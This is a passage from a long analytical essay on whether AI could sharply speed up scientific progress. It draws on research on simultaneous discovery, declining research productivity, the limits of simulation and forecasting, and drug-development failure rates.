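Amodei argues from the history of biology that the returns to intelligence are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique for measuring living things or intervening in them, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. With many more talented and creative researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He gives four reasons:

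- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
- Successful projects are often cheap ones that few people thought promising.
- Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

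Pure luck can't explain why some scientists make more than one major discovery. If a hundred major discoveries fell at random among 10,000 equally able biologists, we would expect fewer than one biologist to have made two. But luck plays a large part within each career. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) studied thousands of scientists' publications and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. To fit the publication records, they also had to include a factor that differed between scientists and stayed stable throughout a career. That factor may be skill, though it could also include a good laboratory or a famous name.

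Success also attracts resources that help produce further success, an effect sociologists call cumulative advantage. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) measured it among young Dutch scientists who had applied for the same grant. Applicants who scored just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as applicants with almost the same score who fell just below it. Some repeat discoverers may therefore owe their second discovery partly to the money and students that followed the first.

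The CRISPR example is weaker than Amodei makes it sound. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA, but they didn't know what the repeats were for. Biologists didn't report until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, and a 2007 experiment showed that these stretches protect bacteria from infection. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. Cleverer biologists might well have got there sooner, but they needed viral DNA sequences to notice the match, and few were available in 1987. Greater intelligence alone would probably have shortened the delay by much less than 25 years.

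Amodei also says that a lack of support from other scientists often delays such discoveries by many years, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. But the inventor already had the idea and needed backing, so the case supports the critics at least as well as it supports Amodei. He could reply that wiser reviewers would have recognised a good idea, so the bottleneck was their judgement. This is plausible, but an AI system that recognised the idea would still have to persuade whoever controlled the money.

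The cheap, unpromising projects that succeeded are hard to interpret without knowing how many failed. If scientists try thousands of them, some will succeed even if nobody is very good at choosing them. Amodei's fourth reason seems stronger, because the wait for each result doesn't limit how many independent discoveries arrive per year. He still doubts that biology could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments and instruments need several rounds of trial and error.

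### Several people, one discovery

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 2012, two groups, one led by the Lithuanian biochemist Virginijus Šikšnys, independently worked out much the same CRISPR cutting tool. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If somebody else would soon have made the same discovery, its timing depended less on one person's brilliance than on the earlier results and instruments that made it possible.

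But the list includes only discoveries that somebody made. The ones that were within reach and that everybody missed leave no record. The psychologist Dean Simonton and others have modelled simultaneous discovery with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur, and the model allows a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose that each discovery within reach gets an average of λ successful attempts in some period. Then:

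share that everybody misses = e^(−λ)

share that exactly one person makes = λe^(−λ)

If λ is 1, nobody makes 37% of the available discoveries, exactly one person makes each of another 37%, and two or more people make each of the remaining 26%. About four in ten of the discoveries that occur are then simultaneous, even though many others are missed. Ten times as many attempts would produce almost all of the available discoveries, but that is only 58% more than before, because most of the extra attempts would duplicate one another.

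If λ is only 0.1, about 5% of discoveries are simultaneous, and ten times as many attempts would yield 6.6 times as many discoveries. So the rarer simultaneous discovery is in a field, the more the field should gain from additional good researchers. The true rate of simultaneous discovery is hard to observe, though. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that scientists often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, which hides many near-duplicates.

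The model also assumes a fixed stock of available discoveries. A new technique such as CRISPR makes many other discoveries possible, and a much better thinker might make some that no human would have made. In either case, the gain could be larger than the model implies.

### From people to machines

In these studies, the benefit of ability continues to the top of the human range, so it probably doesn't stop just beyond the best humans, at least in mathematics. We can't infer from this how a mind far outside that range would perform, particularly in a field where experimenters already extract most of the information in their data.

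It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from being better than other people. Suppose an observatory has 300 nights a year and gives them to the best 30 of 100 astronomers. Those 30 will make nearly all the discoveries, so a comparison of the astronomers would show a very large return to ability. If all 100 became twice as able, they would choose better targets and learn more from each observation, but the observatory would still have only 300 nights, so total discoveries would rise by much less than the comparison suggested. Grants, professorships and places in good laboratories are also limited and competitive, so the studies of individuals probably overstate what more intelligence would add if nothing else changed.

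Some of the obstacles in these studies apply only to people. An AI system doesn't need a professorship, and it doesn't have to grow up near inventors to learn that inventing is possible. Without those obstacles, it could be more productive than an equally capable person. It would still need equipment and, in many fields, colleagues with time to check and use its results.

Amodei's proposal to add "a lot more talented, creative researchers" calls for both more researchers and better ones. AI could supply both, since developers can copy a good system. If a few exceptional people account for most major advances, a thousand copies of an exceptional system could contribute far more than a thousand average scientists. But copies of one system are likely to have similar ideas and blind spots, so their attempts would overlap more than those of a thousand different people.

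## Why does each advance now take more researchers?

The research workforce has grown enormously since the 1930s, which provides a rough test of how much progress extra thinking produces. If a lack of researchers had been the main thing holding technology back, progress should have sped up. Where economists have measured progress, it has mostly stayed steady or slowed down.

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide the growth of a technology by the effort that went into it:

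research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is a percentage, such as the yearly rise in crop yields. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so a laboratory that spends half its budget on equipment counts as having about twice as many researchers as it employs.

### Chips, crops, cancer and the economy

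The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. If we set the effort in 1971 to 1, then:

research productivity in 1971 = 35% / 1 = 35%

research productivity in 2014 = 35% / 18 = 1.9%

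Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. In 1971 a doubling took one unit of effort for two years, or 2 unit-years. By 2014 it took 36 unit-years. There were nearly 22 doublings in between, so each took about 14% more effort than the one before.

Crop yields show a similar pattern. From 1969 to 2009, yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year, while research effort grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, one measure Bloom and colleagues use is years of life saved per published clinical trial. For cancer, this rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. New drugs have also become more expensive to find.

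For the American economy as a whole, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. Since the 1930s, research effort has grown 23-fold and productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity is down by a factor of about 41. These figures imply that each doubling of the economy's productivity takes roughly eight times as much research as the one before. The chip figure, which sceptics usually quote, is much less discouraging. In a follow-up cited by the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund found the same decline in Germany and China.

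All these results depend on measuring progress in percentages. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reasonably asks why progress should be measured this way. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a unit of research effort in 2014 added far more transistors to each chip than one in 1971. Percentages are still the natural unit for living standards and for forecasts of a century's progress in a decade. But the results show only that the same percentage growth takes more and more research, and researchers may still be as inventive as ever.

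### Four explanations

Researchers may have found the easy ideas first. In that case, each level of technology takes more research effort to reach than the last, and extra AI researchers would help in the same way as extra human ones. With ten times the effort, people would reach a given level in a tenth of the time, but growth would then slow again unless the supply of researchers kept increasing. That supply eventually depends on population for human researchers and on how many computers people build for AI researchers.

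Alternatively, each idea may need more equipment. Galileo made discoveries with a handheld telescope, while astronomers now need instruments like the Very Large Telescope in Chile. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) tested this explanation on American data from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure ideas. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research capital is 0.7 to 0.8, and conclude that a shortage of capital has held research back. An elasticity below 1 means that extra researchers can only partly make up for a lack of capital. Adding many AI researchers would then leave most of them waiting for equipment.

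A lack of equipment probably explains only part of the decline in researchers' productivity. The raw figures show no shortage, since research capital grew by 3.4% a year and the research workforce by only 2.1%. Growiec and colleagues also build their capital series from R&D investment in the national accounts, which includes researchers' pay, so the series is a poor measure of equipment such as telescopes and microscopes. When they use total factor productivity instead of patents, the elasticity hardly changes, but researchers' productivity falls by about 2.5% a year even after they allow for capital.

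A third explanation is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper, which showed that American inventors were first patenting at older ages and working in larger teams. Longer training can't explain much by itself, because someone who starts a career at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of their working years. Narrower expertise could matter more if a problem that one person used to understand now needs five people who have to explain their parts to one another.

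This explanation would be the most favorable to AI, because developers train a system once and then copy it, and each copy can draw on chemistry, statistics and engineering together. The advantage is smaller where the important knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill that nobody has written down.

Finally, the added researchers may be less able than the earlier ones. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the workforce tripled. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Researchers who left for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who only just choose research over another career are less able than the average researcher. Most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education, which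 brought in less able students.

The estimate depends heavily on how closely pay follows ability. A halving of researchers' ability is also small beside the 41-fold fall in research productivity, even though that fall began three decades earlier. The fall in ability matters more for the future, because its contribution to the productivity decline should end once the share of people in research stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that allowing for this nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that standard models predict. The problem also wouldn't apply to AI in the same way, since all copies of a system are equally able.

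These explanations can all be partly true. If the cause is training or ability, past experience understates what AI researchers could do, because they would avoid the problem, but it overstates what they could do if the cause is equipment.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues observe growth rather than ideas themselves, and they infer that ideas have become harder to find if growth doesn't keep up with research effort. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk magazine, illustrates how this inference could be wrong. Plant breeders might produce better seeds every year, but if farmers didn't buy them, crop yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

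In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues therefore examine separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth goes with those patents. They matched patents to US Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, which include the many small and unlisted firms that earlier studies missed.

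Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it typically got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues also checked for a general decline in patenting after allowing for firms' research inputs, and found a clear downward trend in only two of the 18 combinations of data and measures they tried.

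The result is less decisive than it sounds, because one of those two declines was in patents granted after allowing for research spending, the most direct of the 18 comparisons. Publicly listed companies received fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and American courts made software easier to patent during these decades.

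Fort and colleagues partly address the worry about quality by counting breakthrough patents, which they define as patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number of breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended higher than it started. This fits the idea that research in each field gets harder as the field matures, while new fields keep opening.

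Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement rather than a countable invention. This choice changes the trend in the data that Growiec and colleagues use. Between 1968 and 2019, patent applications per researcher rose by about 1.1% a year. But if the same applications are divided by the stock of patents already in force, which gives something closer to a growth rate, the figure per researcher fell by about 1.3% a year. Fort and colleagues accept that more patents per dollar do not guarantee faster growth in the stock of ideas. They therefore largely agree with Bloom and colleagues about the facts on this point, but disagree about what to call an idea.

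The sources disagree more about growth. Fort and colleagues find that firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and that this link strengthened over time. But growth from other causes, common to all the firms, weakened after the early 2000s. Asterisk's article attributes the weakness to markets in which productive firms no longer take enough business from unproductive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, points instead to rivalry between firms. Research has become more profitable for firms, but it also goes out of date sooner. If firms gain partly by overtaking one another, research can become more profitable without the whole economy growing faster.

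This criticism could seriously change how we read the economy-wide figure, but it affects the chip figure much less, because a chip has the same number of transistors whether or not it sells.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Nathan Goldschlag works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right that each researcher achieves less, growth needs a huge number of additional researchers. The sceptics' favourite finding would then be an argument for building AI researchers. If ideas are still plentiful and something else prevents firms from turning them into growth, AI researchers would add to a pile of ideas that the economy already uses badly. This is close to Fukuyama's complaint about city water systems.

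### Steady progress from growing effort

Mukunda cites the chip figure as a reason to doubt Amodei's forecast of very fast progress in biology. An online essay, *Scientific stagnation*, argues more generally that problems may get harder as fast as computing power grows, in which case the two would cancel out and the world would carry on much as before.

For chips, difficulty and effort rose together, at about 7% a year. This was partly because the semiconductor industry published roadmaps with targets for each new generation of chips, and companies spent what they needed to meet them. We therefore can't infer much from the steady pace about what would have happened if they had spent ten times as much.

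Optimists reply that the extra effort did produce progress, since chips would have improved more and more slowly without it. If each doubling takes 14% more effort than the last, ten doublings starting in 2014 would take about 700 unit-years of effort, or 39 years for the 2014 workforce. A workforce that kept growing at the old rate would need about 20 years, and one ten times as large as in 2014 would need four. On this arithmetic, rising difficulty cancels out growth in effort only if that growth is as slow as it was in the past.

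The word "workforce" is misleading here, because a unit of effort in these figures is research spending divided by a wage, and that spending also paid for clean rooms, test wafers and time on expensive machines. The 18-fold growth in effort was growth in all of these inputs combined, whereas AI would multiply only the thinking. The optimists' answer therefore assumes either that the other inputs will grow in step or that thinking can replace them.

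The formula for weak links shows how much the speed of research depends on the elasticity. Suppose that people account for two-thirds of research costs, as in Benjamin Jones's example, and that nobody adds any equipment. Suppose also that AI multiplies people's contribution a thousandfold, the scale of increase that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have estimated. With an elasticity of 0.5, research goes three times as fast, and the ten doublings take 13 years. With an elasticity of 0.75, the middle of Growiec and colleagues' range, research goes about 16 times as fast, and the doublings take two and a half years. Research could go faster than in either case if the AI system also chose better experiments.

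If equipment also grew a thousandfold, ten doublings would take two weeks by the same arithmetic. That is impossible with anything like today's factories, where one batch of advanced chips takes around three months to make. Even at one batch per doubling, ten doublings in sequence would take two and a half years. So the optimists need faster tests, or researchers who can manage with fewer, as well as money for equipment.

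## Can better reasoning or simulation replace experiments?

Researchers can run fewer experiments if they learn more from existing results or calculate an answer instead of measuring it. Kelly thinks neither method can replace many experiments. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think human scientists learn only a tiny part of what they could from their data.

### Learning more from old data

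Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone, made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that conveys one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received some 4.2 million bits, which form a picture from another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. From these two, physicists infer how many dimensions the other universe has and guess many of its laws of motion. The third picture forces a major correction, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

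The argument rests on counting bits. At best, one bit of evidence halves the remaining possibilities, so n bits can single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses. For example, an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's writing, says that about 27 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis from 100 million. A photograph contains millions of bits, so the limit on what anyone can learn from it is very high, provided that the bits are relevant to the question. Yudkowsky accepts this condition. Bits that are redundant or uncorrelated with the quantity of interest add nothing.

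The computational physicist who blogs as titotal thinks the condition rules out the apple example. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), he points out that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Webcam footage of two apples falling side by side therefore looks like evidence against Newton's claim that masses attract each other. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg and a sealed, purpose-built apparatus to measure such a force. The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even harder to see, amounting to about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. titotal also reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory.

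Some commenters replied that general relativity is short when written as mathematics, so a superintelligence might well consider it alongside Newton's theory. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that the theory would be under consideration. Better inference of this kind makes candidate theories more likely to be right, but the superintelligence would still need observations, such as those of Mercury's orbit, to know which theory is right.

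Einstein is Yudkowsky's main historical example. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky says that Einstein inferred the law of gravity from the form of other physical laws and used Mercury's orbit only to check the finished theory. But in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's orbit from an earlier version of the theory, which accounted for less than half of the known discrepancy. When Einstein abandoned that version in 1915, he gave this failure as one of his reasons. So he did need data to correct him, but I think this history supports Yudkowsky's broader point better than his own account does, because astronomers had published the crucial number in 1859 and nobody had been able to explain it.

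Yudkowsky also warns that people remember those who guessed right from little evidence and forget the many who guessed wrong.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists inventions that came long after people had the materials for them, such as the hot-air balloon and the microscope. These delays suggest that ingenuity was scarce, though somebody still had to build the balloon and test it. The essay also cites a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits. They could do this because they already knew what he looked like. An observer who has a lot of evidence about similar things can learn a lot from a little new evidence.

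*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers Kelly's kind of objection. It concedes that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But it says they could run many quick, unreliable tests instead of one slow one, or combine several tests and do the hard work of separating the results afterwards. They could also build a device that works whichever theory is right. Engineers already test new software constantly because a trial costs almost nothing, but they plan a space probe for years and pack it with instruments. How much people think before each test depends partly on how expensive thinking and testing are, so inexpensive AI thinking should reduce the number of tests per discovery. It can't eliminate tests, because even a carefully planned probe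 must fly to collect its data.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), by Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer, models the opposite case, in which intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next, never how long the test takes. Suppose one agent always picks the best hypothesis, while another does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The first is then at most ten times as fast, however rare good hypotheses are. Even the first agent needs 902 units of time to finish when each test takes 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test takes one. The model illustrates Kelly's view clearly but can't show that it's true, because Luuk assumes that no amount of thinking replaces or shortens a test. The tenfold limit also depends on how good the weaker agent is, and would be a thousandfold if that agent chose well only one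 time in a thousand.

### Calculating instead of measuring

Molecules provide a good test of Kelly's claim that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate molecules, can simulate roughly 100 microseconds per day of the motion of a million atoms. At that rate, a full second would take about 27 years. The calculation is already simplified because it approximates the forces between atoms, and a human cell has something like a hundred million times as many atoms.

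On The Technium, Kelly goes further and says that everything real makes some difference. That may be true, but the difference is often too small to matter. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from the masses, positions and speeds of a few bodies, and can ignore almost everything else about them. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, calls such shortcuts "pockets of computational reducibility". He argues that infinitely many exist even in systems that nobody can predict as a whole without simulating every step. This is encouraging for science in general, but a researcher can't infer from it whether a particular answer has a shortcut.

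Materials science shows what happens when people know the law exactly and still can't use it. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In principle, Schrödinger's equation gives the answer. But the electrons all affect one another, so a description of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction needs this many numbers:

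size of the description = K^(3N)

One unit of salt (one sodium atom and one chlorine atom) has 28 electrons. Describing their wavefunction on a grid with only ten points in each direction for each electron takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore solve easier equations. The most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the separate electrons with their overall density. Its simplest version often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method, called GW, was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev. GW's computing time also grows faster with the number of electrons. If the simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons, GW might take 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, the simple method would take about 17 hours and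 GW about two years. For 10,000, the simple method would take about two years and GW about 19,000 years.

A superintelligence might find a better approximation. Density functional theory came from hard thinking, and it turned an impossible calculation into one that takes minutes. Nobody has shown how much further such ideas can go, so the errors of present methods may not be permanent. But those errors show that we can know the laws of physics without being able to work out what they imply. Even rough calculations can narrow thousands of candidate materials to a few worth making, which again raises the hit rate.

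### What thinking cannot supply

Some questions cannot be answered because nobody has collected the necessary facts. Even someone who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly could not calculate the band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its impurities and temperature. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on their website, says that even aliens with far more advanced science could not work out the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun.

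Chaos, which is on Amodei's list of limits, is harder to overcome, because errors keep doubling and even much better measurements help only a little:

useful forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

If forecast errors double every day and a half, each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by about five days, the time errors take to double 3.3 times. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar figure with detailed simulations of day-to-day weather, but found much smaller potential gains for small events such as thunderstorms.

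Smith suggests on Noahpinion that some systems that seem chaotic may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that an AI system could still exploit. Linguists never found simple laws that let a machine converse, yet language models now do so. Smith wonders whether turbulence, plasma and economies might be similar. This is only a possibility, but it is a good reason not to assume that a subject is chaotic just because people have failed to predict it.

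Irreducible error is what remains for the best possible forecaster. Suppose that, given everything anybody could know, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasters often score a prediction by its squared error, which for a forecast p and a true chance q averages:

average error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22. Most of the error comes from chance, so a real difference in judgement changes the score very little.

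Chollet's claim that intelligence has an optimum is consistent with this. He defines intelligence as the ratio at which a mind converts information into skill, and no mind can extract more information from data than they contain. The dispute is about how far people fall short of the optimum, which varies greatly by task. Human chess players were nowhere near it, since programs can now beat the best of them with a handicap worth more than two pawns, but people may be fairly close to it at recognising Napoleon.

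### Known laws or dense records

Calculation has replaced tests mainly where researchers know the governing laws and can compute with them accurately enough, or where they have measured so many similar cases that a new one falls between the old ones.

Aircraft wings are an example of the first. The equations of airflow date from the nineteenth century, and computers made them practical for design. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. Some of the reduction may reflect experience with earlier wings. Engineers still needed the tunnel because calculating every small eddy around an airliner requires too much computing power. Philippe Spalart of Boeing estimated in 2000 that this would become feasible in about 2080. Engineers instead use approximate models of turbulence, which they adjust to fit measurements and trust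 least when the air separates from the wing, as in a stall. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem answered a question in pure mathematics about these equations, and does not by itself reduce the computation needed to simulate airflow over a wing.

Weather forecasting combines known laws with dense records. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on decades of global weather data and thousands of past storms. AFP reported in November 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Conventional weather forecasts have gained about one day per decade, so this is a large improvement. It didn't require a new generation of satellites, which means forecasters had been underusing their observations, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But using them better added only one day, and chaos makes each further day harder to gain.

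Records of past experiments mattered more than the laws of physics in predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. Simulating the physics of folding had not solved the problem in general. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. In 2020 many of its predictions came close to the accuracy of experiments, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, most of which biologists would never have measured. In the scenario that Kelly quoted in 2008, a machine works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, and that step no longer looks far-fetched.

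AlphaFold has not made structure experiments obsolete. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that even some with the highest confidence scores were wrong in places, so they recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. Even a correct structure doesn't show how a protein behaves among the thousands of others in a cell, and the database of measured structures is much less useful for working that out.

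### Elections and wars

Politics has no equations like those for airflow, and wars differ from one another more than storms do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think trained people are already close to the limit of how accurate these forecasts can be.

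AI systems have since caught up with those people. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI programs. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) also found a tie, on different questions, between AI models and people with exceptional forecasting records.

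*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) lists Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead of people among those that have already proved false or soon will. That is premature, because AI has not pulled clearly ahead in these comparisons. A tie could mean that both have reached the limit, but it could also mean that AI is still improving and has only just caught up with people.

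Some AI systems may also be copying human forecasts. *The copier line* compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with prediction markets, where people bet on events. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest here, but the worry is reasonable, because a program that copies market prices will only match their accuracy even if better forecasts are possible.

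*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate how much forecasting could improve. A 2010 study had found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep matches even. Using several analogies, including the progress of chess programs, he estimates that when a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, the best possible forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He admits that the analogies are loose. A gain of that size would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but leave most of the uncertainty in place.

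Politics also changes in response to forecasts. Carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments react to one another's moves (Lawfare, *Myth of the AI Oracle*). For science, a gap in how forecasting is tested matters more. Most tests cover whether something will happen. Few cover how one event would change the chances of another, which is the kind of forecast somebody choosing an experiment needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes this gap as still open.

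### Cells and patients

Living systems mostly lack both advantages. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in a cell but can't use them to compute what a whole cell will do, and biologists have no equations for a cell that work as well as those for airflow. There is plenty of data on DNA sequences and protein shapes, but much less on what happens when somebody intervenes. In 2017, Rita Santos and colleagues counted 667 human proteins, out of roughly 20,000, that approved drugs act on. For most of the others, there is little or no record of how blocking them with a drug would affect a patient.

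Laboratories can fill some of these gaps quickly, because they can switch off thousands of genes in parallel in cultured cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several AI models that predict how such changes affect a cell's other genes, and none beat a simple linear formula. Biologists are now collecting much larger data sets, so later models may do better. Patient data accumulate far more slowly, since an effect on survival can take years to appear. Animal experiments are faster, but animals are often poor substitutes for patients.

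## Why do most drug candidates fail, and has AI changed that?

Drug companies spend years testing candidates on cells and animals, yet more than nine in ten of those that reach human trials fail. Choosing better candidates could therefore raise the success rate a great deal. Researchers have failure rates going back to the 1960s, so they can check whether faster tools and easier ways to generate ideas have helped.

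### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers hope to treat a disease by acting on. Machines test huge collections of compounds to see which bind to it. Chemists then make many variants of the best few, looking for one that is potent, reaches the right tissue and seems safe. They test that compound on cells and animals. Steven Paul and colleagues estimated in 2010 that about 35% of projects get from a target to human trials.

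Human trials have three phases, and a regulator then reviews the results. Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, calculated success rates from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, which Chancellor (2024) reports in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

| Stage | Main question | Share that pass | Left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and how does the body handle it? | 47.3% | 47.3 |
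| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28.0% | 13.2 |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 55.0% | 7.3 |
| Regulator's review | Is the evidence good enough? | 91.8% | 6.7 |

Only 6.7% of the programmes that start Phase I end in approval. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against four diseases counts four times. The approval rate varies from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease. If 35% of projects still get from the choice of a target to Phase I, as Paul estimated, then about one project in forty ends in approval.

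An analysis published in 2014 put the overall success rate at 10.4%. Part of the fall since then may reflect better decisions. In 2006–08 more than 75% of programmes passed Phase I, and by 2021–23 fewer than 40% did. Chancellor explains that companies used to use Phase I to check safety in healthy volunteers, but now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works. Dropping a drug that would fail later saves the cost of a larger trial. But success rates in Phases II and III have also fallen, and earlier screening doesn't explain that.

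The table also shows how much perfect judgement could save. Each approval now takes about 15 programmes in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. A company that knew in advance which candidates would succeed would need only one programme at each stage. It would avoid 14 of the 15 Phase I programmes but only one of the two in Phase III, where trials are largest and most expensive.

### Eroom's law

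In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors divided the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the industry's research spending. They found that approvals per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, which is a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

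Over the same period the tools of drug research improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Screening a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

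The 2012 paper proposed four causes for the decline:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on the best old ones, which become very cheap when their patents expire. Songwriters would face the same difficulty if people never tired of the Beatles and could get their records for almost nothing.
- The "cautious regulator" problem. Regulators tighten the rules after a drug harms people, and seldom loosen them again.
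- The "throw money at it" tendency. Companies with large profits added staff and projects in the hope of beating their rivals.
- The "basic research–brute force" bias. The industry overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

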